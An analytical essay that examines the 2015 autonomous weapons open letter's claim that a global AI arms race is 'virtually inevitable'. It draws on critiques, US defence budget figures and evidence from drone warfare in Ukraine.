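# The 2015 autonomous weapons letter's claim that "a global arms race is virtually inevitable"

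## The 2015 letter and what its sentence claims

AI and robotics researchers issued a short open letter on autonomous weapons on 28 July 2015, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. They used the term for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and based this request largely on a prediction. If one major military power went ahead with AI weapons, they wrote, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", as common as the Soviet-designed rifle. Scholars who use "arms race" strictly mean an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, caused by their rivalry, but the phrase is also used loosely for any military competition.

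### Who wrote it and who signed it

The American public broadcaster GBH (2015) reported that the idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In April 2015, three months before the letter appeared, Russell spoke in Geneva to states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. He told the diplomats that such weapons would end up as cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. Seven years later, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell recalled that the Americans and the British reacted badly, and that AI researchers who favoured a treaty decided slide presentations would not win the argument.

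Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, named Russell as one of the letter's primary authors. In Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, described herself as another of the drafters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, presented the letter to the press with Russell and took journalists' questions. He said "we" had chosen its wording, which suggests he helped write it, though he did not call himself an author. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, "helped organize" the letter, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) by the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute. It also hosted the text, verified signatures and kept the list of signatories.

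The number of signatories grew quickly, and the share who were researchers fell. At launch the Associated Press (2015) counted 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts. A day later Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. Roff wrote of 16,000 signatories in August. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015, later updated) gives 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others by 15 January 2016, and Russell's figures from 2022 are 4,667 and nearly 27,000. In 2026 the institute's page showed 34,378 signatures. Researchers in the field made up about half the list on the first day and roughly one in seven in later counts that separated the two groups. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the famous names in the headlines, were among the other endorsers, but the researchers included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun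 and Geoffrey Hinton, as an early copy in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* shows.

Some people cite the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) as a 2016 document because it carries the publication date 9 February 2016, directly above a note that it was announced on 28 July. The institute gives no reason for the later date, which most likely belongs to the web page and not to the letter. The page for the institute's earlier open letter on AI research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, although Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced that letter on 11 January 2015. The web address of the weapons letter also changed. A copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), which dates from before mid-January 2016 judging by its signature count, gives one address on the institute's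 site, and by 2018 critics of the letter were citing another. A rebuilt website would explain both the later dates and the change of address.

### What the signatories meant by an autonomous weapon

The letter's opening sentence defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This includes, for example, armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit pre-set criteria, but excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". In a radio interview, WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015), Russell explained that a drone's human operator looks through the camera, decides what is a target and decides whether to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon does all of that itself.

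The definition depends on whether a human or the machine picks the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is or how far it flies alone. On the most natural reading, it excludes a drone whose pilot chooses a tank and whose software only steers the last few hundred metres, which engineers call terminal guidance, however much AI the steering requires. A much cruder machine that attacks whatever moves in a given area meets the definition.

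Many weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, sound a lot like autonomy, and that one could argue autonomous weapons had already arrived. He said the drafters had deliberately left the term imprecise so that diplomats would have room to bargain at the end of a negotiation. That imprecision makes sense at the start of treaty talks, but it weakens the prediction, because nobody can tell whether a race in autonomous weapons has begun without knowing which weapons to count.

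### The prediction as a chain

With the sentences around it, the arms-race sentence yields an argument in four steps:

1. A major military power "pushes ahead with AI weapon development".
2. A global arms race then becomes "virtually inevitable".
3. Autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so they become cheap enough for all significant powers to mass-produce. In time they reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.
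4. States should therefore prevent the race with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The condition is the vaguest part of the sentence. "Pushes ahead" might mean paying for research, announcing a programme, fielding a weapon or using one in war. If paying for research is enough, several countries had met the condition before the letter appeared. *Is a Killer Robot Arms Race Inevitable?*, published in The Diplomat the week the letter was launched, described American research on autonomous weapon systems as "soaring" and gave the Navy's work on swarms of small attack drones as an example. If "pushes ahead" means deployment in quantity, the condition was still unmet. That November, Human Rights Watch (2015) made a more precise claim, that if one nation *acquires* the weapons, others "may feel they have to follow suit". This claim is easier to check, but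 much weaker than "virtually inevitable".

The term "AI weapon" is also broader than "autonomous weapon". An army can use AI to plan a weapon's route or sharpen its images while a soldier makes every decision to fire. Countries could therefore race to develop AI weapons without racing to develop autonomous ones. Anyone who wants to credit the signatories with a correct forecast has to show competition over weapons that choose their own targets, or else acknowledge testing a claim about a broader class of weapons than the signatories wanted to ban.

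The inference from one power's push to a global race would be weakened if a major power built and fielded autonomous weapons while its rivals carried on as before. It would also be weakened if many states built them, but each for its own reasons, such as a war already under way or the falling price of commercial parts. That would not be a race in the strict sense, because the rivals' moves would not be the cause. Roff's definition in her Defense One article, "interactive competitions between rival states" that build up particular weapons or forces over time, also requires this. The word "global" makes the claim stronger still, since two countries racing each other is not obviously a global race. "Virtually" allows for exceptions, but only a few. Because there are few major military powers, a claim of near-certainty about them can rarely be tested, and one clear failure would be strong evidence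 against it.

It is unclear whether the "if" at the start of the sentence still governs the step to cheap weapons everywhere. Russell spoke as though it did, saying in the radio interview that once you have an arms race, you have millions or even billions of these devices on sale at very low cost. But the reason given in the letter, that the weapons need no scarce materials, does not depend on a race. If that reason is good, the weapons could become cheap through ordinary progress in consumer electronics, with no great power in the lead. The forecast would be wrong if the weapons stayed expensive and in few hands. If they spread without a race, it would come true, but the arms race would not be the explanation. At least one signatory did not believe in this step. Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and war studies at the University of North Carolina, dismissed the danger from small actors when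 Communications of the ACM asked him about it, and said the threat lay in superpowers' stockpiles.

The case for a ban requires more than the prediction that if any power pushes ahead, there will be a race. It also requires that if no power pushes ahead, there will be no race, which does not follow from the prediction. The word "any" makes the danger vivid, since a single state can start a race, but it also means that a ban has to restrain every major military power. Evidence that the main powers would never accept a ban, or would cheat under one undetected, would count against the step from the prediction to a ban, even if everything before that step were true.

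The word "offensive" is also imprecise. Walsh, writing on launch day in The Conversation, said that conventional forces could keep any defensive technologies they liked, and Russell noted that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, which kill no one. Sentry robots are a harder case. When the radio interviewer asked for an example of the technology already in use, Russell named the ones in Korea's demilitarised zone, which could track a person two miles away and, at the flip of a switch, shoot without human permission. A gun that guards a border is clearly defensive, so the ban might well not have covered his own example. "Meaningful human control" is imprecise too. Roff warned that an operator might push the button and still lack meaningful control if machines had done all the thinking beforehand.

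### How the "if" went missing

Reporters had the text under embargo until the afternoon of 27 July, US Eastern time, and the first stories ran that day. An intern at Human Rights Watch later gathered 1,821 articles for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015). Three of the headlines from 27 July in that collection give the flavour:

- CNBC: "Hawking, Musk warn of 'inevitable' AI arms race"
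- Wired UK: "Musk, Hawking warn of 'inevitable' killer robot arms race"
- Daily Mail: "AI will make a global arms race 'virtually inevitable'"

CNBC, Wired UK and the Daily Mail all dropped the condition, and the first two also dropped "virtually". The Daily Mail's editors named AI itself as the cause, whereas the signatories had blamed a decision by a military power. Common Dreams (2015) opened with the same unqualified forecast but quoted the full sentence further down. The next day, the headline of The Next Web's *The Artificial Intelligence AK-47* (2015) described a cheap, replicable autonomous weapon, rather than the arms race, as "inevitable".

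Other outlets were more careful. The Associated Press and FOX61, a local television station, kept the "if". The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking* used a different condition, saying a race was almost sure to come unless nations banned the weapons. That is close to what the signatories wanted readers to conclude, but it assumes that one power will push ahead. Journalists were not the only ones who changed the claim. Walsh's own summary in The Conversation was that "there is likely to be an arms race", which drops the condition and softens "virtually inevitable" to "likely". More than a year later, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), by an arms-control specialist, still described the letter as a warning against an "impending" race.

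Dropping the condition matters because the case for a ban depends on it. The drafters framed the choice as whether to start an arms race or prevent one, and that choice exists only if the race would follow from some state's decision. Without that condition a ban looks futile, and The Next Web's writer concluded that it would "most likely count for nothing". The headline writers have a point, though, if a major power was already pushing ahead in July 2015. In that case the condition had been met by the time the letter was published, and the conditional makes the same prediction as the flat forecast.

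### The critique by Ganascia, Tessier and Powers

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), two French computer scientists and an American philosopher, gave the letter its closest reading. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, they reprinted it with numbered lines and went through it almost phrase by phrase. They shared the signatories' unease but argued that the science did not support the conclusion. Many of their objections concern other parts of the letter. They doubted that autonomous weapons would be "ideal" for assassination or ethnic killing, disliked the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear arms, and pointed out that chemists had in fact built chemical weapons. Four of their objections concern the arms-race sentence.

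The soundest criticism concerns the letter's vocabulary. Ganascia and colleagues observed that it used "autonomous weapon", "AI weapon" and "AI arms" interchangeably, though a weapon may contain AI without being autonomous, and an autopilot may be modestly autonomous without any AI. This affects the arms race claim directly, because its condition is about AI weapons while the ban is on autonomous ones. They also noticed that the letter's definition was a truncated version of one in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which has the qualifier "once activated" and explicitly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. That omission matters less, since the letter's examples make the intended meaning fairly clear.

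They also doubted that anyone could build the weapons soon. They argued that a machine would have to tell a child soldier from a child playing at war, and that if people cannot do this from photographs, no training data will teach a machine to do it. They expected such problems to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". That would rule out a race only if states insisted on weapons that can obey the laws of war, and states may race for weapons that fall well short of that. Russell argued in his 2022 article that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is adequate by military standards, and that a military can always send three. He added that autonomous weapons were already in use in some conflicts.

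The most interesting objection from Ganascia and colleagues is logical. They called the race "probable" and the Kalashnikov outcome "possible", but found the two "jointly implausible". If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, the weapons will not soon be cheap enough for everyone. Nuclear arms, for example, set off a race but stayed with a few states. However, the critics themselves added the assumption that only major powers can develop the weapons. The letter said that a push by a major power would be *enough* to start a race, which is compatible with lesser powers copying the weapons. The critics partly conceded this when they allowed that major powers might develop the weapons first and others replicate the results. They also remarked that cheap, widespread weapons would give the major powers a strong incentive to stay "a step ahead", which sounds very like an arms race.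 The objection still leaves a question about timing and quality, namely whether the weapons that spread are the ones the great powers compete over or cruder versions of them.

Finally, they denied that the condition was being met. They wrote that "there is a ban" and that states were not racing to deploy the weapons. They meant the same Pentagon directive, which they mistook for a ten-year moratorium. Roff had pointed out three years earlier that the directive let the United States deploy fully autonomous weapons if the responsible under secretaries of defense signed off.

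## Would one power's move start an arms race?

The signatories did not explain why one power's push would lead the others to follow. A month later in Defense One, Roff offered an explanation that begins with the fear of losing ground. The United States had relied for decades on having better technology than any potential enemy. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was warning that if this lead eroded too far, American forces would deter less and interventions overseas would cost more. By this reasoning, a state loses whenever a rival gains, even if its own forces are as good as before.

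Robert Work expected future forces to pair people closely with machines and to field swarms of cheap unmanned craft. Roff argued that if the United States began to fight this way, or merely became able to, its competitors would want to do the same. They could also afford to, since a computer the size of a credit card cost $30 and, unlike nuclear arms, the weapons didn't depend on materials that are hard to get. Once rivals had copied the weapons, the Americans would fear for their lead again and develop the technology further. Roff expected this cycle to give the leading powers stronger AI while older, cruder systems passed to other states and to armed groups. This partly answers Ganascia and colleagues, who doubted that a great-power race could coexist with cheap weapons for everyone.

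Recent AI development partly supports the copying step. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first, although OpenAI had kept its methods quiet. Once competitors saw that the approach worked, they knew where to put their effort. Arbel and Tokson also give the counterexample of stealth aircraft, where the leader has stayed ahead for decades because its advantage lies in factories and manufacturing know-how. Autonomous weapons probably fall between the two, since rivals can easily copy software but not the capacity for mass production.

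Roff admitted in passing that America's competitors "already want it". If so, an American push might speed up their programmes but would not be the reason for them. She also did not consider that a state that fears swarms can buy defences against them instead of building its own. Her mechanism makes imitation likely for a rival with money and engineers, but it does not show that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".

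### The security dilemma and the race in speed

Roff's cycle is a case of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states may arm in response, and everyone can end up worse off although nobody wanted a war. Fear of what a rival might be developing can be enough to make a state arm. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of poison gas in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Germany took up gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

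A security dilemma can give states a reason to race, but it does not make a race inevitable. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that arming is sometimes rational even if the rival will respond, but that in other situations a state does better with restraint or arms control.

Autonomous weapons extend the dilemma to reaction times, in what Scharre calls an "arms race in speed". If two navies both require an officer to approve every shot and one hands the decision to software, that navy will react much faster. The other then has to automate too or risk losing engagements, even if its officers trust their own judgement more than the software's. Robert Work asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that decided faster but badly. Once both sides have automated, neither has an advantage, and both have less control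 over how a war escalates or ends. Something similar happened in financial markets, where trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading, but nobody has that authority over states at war.

This kind of race bears directly on the letter, because each side gives up the human decision to fire. It also has a precedent. Scharre, who named the race in speed, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, for attacks that come too fast for a crew to handle. But forces have seldom used the automated modes in combat, and the domain has stayed narrow. He thought it might take several decades for machines to take over fighting on a large scale. He saw strong competitive pressure to remove humans "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", but also resistance from American officers,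 who firmly believe that humans should stay in the loop.

### Scharre's case against the phrase

Scharre nevertheless opens his 2021 article by quoting the letter's sentence and answers that there is no AI arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries may well race to adopt such a technology, and the result can change the balance of power. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. But a race to build factories is not an arms race, even if the winner can later afford a larger army.

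This is a good argument against calling the whole contest between American and Chinese AI companies an arms race. It is a weaker argument against the letter, whose signatories were predicting a race in weapons, although their phrase "global AI arms race" made the two easy to confuse.

His other argument is about money. Scharre takes his definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who set several conditions for an arms race:

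- The military spending of two or more nations grows abnormally fast at the same time.
- The growth comes from the competition between them, not from domestic causes.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace found that military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 per cent in an arms race, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of rivalry and comparable strength for an arms race, but says their spending on military AI is far too small. Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Adding private investment would raise the total, but most of that money does not go into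 weapons.

The 0.7 per cent figure shows that AI was not driving the American defence budget in 2020, but not how fast military AI was growing, since a small item can double every year and remain small. Spending is also an awkward measure for weapons valued mainly for being cheap. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion programme to supply about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is under $3,000 each. The Army could buy ten times as many for less than 1 per cent of a year's defence budget, so two rivals could build enormous drone fleets against each other without approaching Wallace's threshold. That would count as a race under Roff's 2015 definition, which requires only an interactive build-up of particular weapons or forces.

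Roff later came to reject the phrase, in a 2019 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article titled "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one". Mecklin's introduction to that issue, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her argument that countries competing over technology across their whole economies "and in warfare" are not in an arms race, and that describing the competition in military terms could lead to policies that make conflict more likely. This mostly contradicts the looser usage that had developed since 2015. Her earlier article was about rival states building AI-assisted weapons, and a person can consistently fear that race while denying that all competition in AI is one. Her two positions are still in some tension, because "and in warfare" includes military uses in the competition that she no longer wanted to call a race.

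### Wallace's test on current budgets

Planned American spending on military autonomy has grown a great deal since 2020. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026. In late 2025 it created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) to bring together its work on drones and autonomy. It requested about $54 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before. The new request is about 3.6 per cent of a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget, five times the share Scharre reported for AI research in 2020.

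The jump from $225.9 million is misleading, because part of it comes from moving existing programmes into one new office. The $13.4 billion is a fairer starting point, and it gives a fourfold rise. But much of the new money is not for autonomous weapons. Oliverio breaks down a request of $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, which appears to be largely the same money:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
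|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Unmanned systems and collaborative autonomy together come to $21.4 billion, about 60 per cent more than the previous year's $13.4 billion, if the categories match. However, some unmanned systems may be remotely piloted, and the letter's definition excludes those. Collaborative autonomy, the item most clearly about machines acting on their own, is 0.3 per cent of the defence request.

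Wallace's threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, and here the answer depends on Congress. The administration sought a 44 per cent increase in military spending for 2027, as Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports. That implies a 2026 total of about $1.04 trillion. Of the $1.5 trillion, $1.15 trillion was to go through the regular budget process and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the 60 votes it normally needs. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* describes a smaller regular bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, not yet law. And the Democrat likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee is talking about a cap of $1 trillion, according to McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*. These totals may not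 cover exactly the same accounts, so the growth rates are rough:

| Outcome for fiscal 2027 | Total | Change on 2026, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | $1.5 trillion | +44% |
| Regular part of the request only | $1.15 trillion | about +10% |
| Senate committee's bill | nearly $1.1 trillion | about +5% |
| Cap under discussion in the House | $1 trillion | about −4% |

Only the full request clearly passes Wallace's threshold, and it looks very unlikely to become law. The House adopted a budget resolution in July, but the related plan included only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on a resolution before the midterm elections. The Democrats then won both chambers, so Republicans will lose the reconciliation route in January. *Thune says it's still an "open question"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that on 18 November John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate,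 called it an "open question" whether he had the votes. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that his party had given up hope by the next day.

Most of the drone money depends on that package. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that he wanted about $50 billion from it for autonomous and robotic systems, though Oliverio cautions that this may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion. The Senate committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that without reconciliation the Pentagon would weigh how many expensive traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones. If it made that trade, spending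 on autonomous weapons could climb steeply while total spending stayed flat, and Wallace's test would not detect the increase.

Hegseth's plans for a new military command face the same uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo says the command should begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command, although the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Its start-up money is also meant to come from reconciliation (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The Pentagon plainly intends to build autonomous weapons in quantity, but it does not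 yet have the money.

An arms race also needs a second country. Neither China nor Russia publishes a figure for autonomous weapons comparable to DAWG's, so only total military spending can be compared. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 China's spending rose by 7 per cent after inflation and Russia's by 38 per cent. China's growth is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Russia's is far above the threshold, but its war in Ukraine explains the increase better than competition with American drone programmes does. On these figures, no two rivals are driving each other's budgets up at arms-race rates. Whether they are racing in autonomous weapons specifically remains unknown without Chinese and Russian figures.

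### Haste without a race

Scharre objected to the phrase on practical grounds, because officials who believe they are in a race may field AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case therefore shows that skipping tests can be deadly, but not that talk of a race makes militaries skip them.

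Better evidence for that link comes from Hegseth. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI that imperfectly follows human intentions. Scharre had warned about this reasoning about five years earlier. Arbel and Tokson also argue that such talk can create the security dilemma it describes, since each country's hurried investment looks like a threat to the other. If they are right, a race could begin without any power gaining a real lead, and repeating that a race is inevitable would make one more likely.

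Scharre more recently told 80,000 Hours that what matters most is working out how to use a technology, as armies once had to with the tank, rather than getting it first or having the best version. Militaries can compete in this kind of adoption without abnormal spending. The competition can still push both sides towards autonomy if autonomous weapons prove better in battle.

### Did a major power's push set off the build-up?

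Events up to 2021 do not fit the letter's prediction well. If paying for research counts as pushing ahead, the United States had met the letter's condition by 2015. Six years later, Scharre still found military AI spending too small to call a race. The signatories set no deadline, so a slow reaction could still fit their prediction, but "virtually inevitable" suggests something stronger than several years of modest research budgets.

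The large American requests came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which both armies came to use cheap drones in huge numbers. Scharre's comments to 80,000 Hours suggest why a war would have more effect than a research programme. Militaries, he said, are cautious about new ways of fighting because they never really know what works until they fight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly concludes that wars other than those between great powers probably speed up military competition in AI, because they serve as testing grounds and spread what the armies learn. It adds that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Its conclusion is qualitative and does not estimate the size of the effect.

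The Pentagon also seems to be applying lessons from a war more than responding to a rival's autonomous weapons. The new command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build affordable unmanned forces at scale while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do, and it doesn't mention a rival. But rivalry is still part of the explanation. American officials often justify speed in AI by pointing to China, and a government will worry more about a weapon that has worked in Ukraine if it expects its main competitor to buy it too.

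Most plausibly, the war showed what cheap drones could do, and fear of falling behind then gave governments outside the war a reason to act on it. This account keeps much of Roff's mechanism but changes the trigger. Russia's invasion was not the push the letter described, even though Russia is a major military power. The signatories wrote about a power pushing ahead with AI weapon development, but Russia set off this build-up by starting a war that both sides expected to fight mostly with other weapons.

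## Have autonomous weapons become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs?

The war in Ukraine is also the best test so far of the letter's other forecast, that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories reasoned that these weapons, unlike nuclear arms, need no rare materials, so the major powers could mass-produce them cheaply and some would end up with terrorists and warlords.

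### How the rifle spread

In a 2007 World Bank working paper, the economist Phillip Killicoat estimated that there were about 100 million Kalashnikov-type rifles, a fifth of the world's firearms. The rifle is simple enough for a recruit to learn quickly, and it tolerates dirt and neglect. The Soviet Union licensed allies to make it, and other factories copied it without permission. The rifles work for decades, so when armies shrank or collapsed, dealers sold the large stocks they left behind from one war to the next.

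Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, replied to the letter on the day it came out. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he attributed the rifle's success largely to geopolitics. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after its collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. The American M16 needs no rare materials either, but it never became the standard weapon of small wars. If Simpson is right, cheap materials allow a weapon to spread, but how far it spreads depends a good deal on which governments supply it.

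Drones with AI guidance, like the rifle, are easy to use. Soldiers can learn the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukrainian developers save time and money by building on open-source image-recognition software, which anyone can download.

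In other ways they are unlike rifles. An attack drone destroys itself on use, like a round of ammunition, so a war leaves behind factories and trained people more than a stock of old weapons. Developers also have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. CSIS found that an opponent can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer if the maker has encrypted the software.

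Drone makers also depend on imports. China has banned sales of key drone parts to Ukraine, and Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in a single new Russian drone, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports. The letter's point about raw materials still holds, because both countries have kept building drones in enormous numbers. But suppliers of chips or motors have some power to slow drone production, and nobody has that power over a workshop that makes rifles.

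### Price and volume

The cheapest common attack drone is the FPV ("first-person view"), which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. One costs about $400. In an extreme case, a Ukrainian FPV destroyed a $19 million Russian Mi-28 helicopter (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*).

Terminal guidance adds little to the price of an FPV drone. In September 2025 the Ukrainian companies Vyriy and The Fourth Law began mass-producing an FPV drone with guidance for 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) each. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reports The Fourth Law's chief executive as saying that the guidance had raised the cost by 10 per cent. Trade reports price the company's module somewhat higher, at around $70 in DroneXL (2026) and $100 in UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter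 Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

The kits that foreign companies supply cost far more. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (2025), the United States paid about $50 million for 33,000 of them, or roughly $1,500 each. Long-range drones cost $110,000 to $300,000, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*. The comparison with a rifle therefore holds only for short-range drones.

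Ukraine's drone production has grown very fast. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, put output at about 2.2 million for 2024. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 President Zelensky was claiming 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million. He may have meant capacity rather than output, since KSE Institute (2025), a research group in Kyiv, had given the same figure for the country's capacity eight months earlier.

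Government purchases suggest that he was nearly right. Ukraine set aside around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). That averages over 3,000 euros each, so the order must include many drones that cost much more than a basic FPV. By October the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

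Russia's output is harder to establish. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones that Russia used against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone. The Shahed is an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, which makes it the closest parallel to the Kalashnikov's history of licensed production. But it normally flies to coordinates that a person entered beforehand, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the letter's sense.

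### Why armies pay for guidance

Terminal guidance mainly counters jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected a moving car on his screen and let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the car on its own. On the battlefield, the software takes over for the last 500 metres or so, and jamming no longer matters much.

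From interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At a 15 per cent success rate, a $400 drone costs about $2,700 per hit. At 75 per cent, a $450 drone costs $600. The manufacturers have a product to sell, but even if guidance only doubled the success rate, the low end of The Fourth Law's claim, it would cut the cost of a hit by almost half. That saving would make guidance attractive to an army under heavy jamming even if it did not fear a rival's "AI weapons".

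How many drones carry it is much less certain than the price. Three purchases give a sense of scale:

- In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when the country built nearly 2 million of all kinds.
- The American contract of 2025 covered 33,000 guidance kits.
- In July 2026 manufacturers began delivering 50,000 guided drones that Germany had paid for, as Janes (2026) reported.

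Together they come to 93,000, about 1 per cent of the drones in Ukraine's 2026 purchasing plan. The real share must be higher, because these contracts leave out most of what Ukrainian companies sell directly to their own army. DroneXL describes last-stretch guidance as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the Institute for the Study of War's judgement, made a few months earlier, that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Fourth Law's chief executive predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have such systems within nine months. A year later NPR reported only that dozens of units were using his company's drone.

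Jamming gives armies a reason to buy autonomous drones, but they can also get round it without AI. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine's military received 374,000 of these in 2025 and nearly as many again by the following April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is several times the number of guided drones in the known contracts.

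### Which drones choose their own targets

A person still controls most attack drones in Ukraine until impact or shortly before. CSIS reports that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones with terminal guidance need less piloting, but a person still picks the target, so neither kind meets the letter's definition of autonomous weapons. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, the 117 Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 had software that could finish an attack after losing contact, but humans had chosen the targets.

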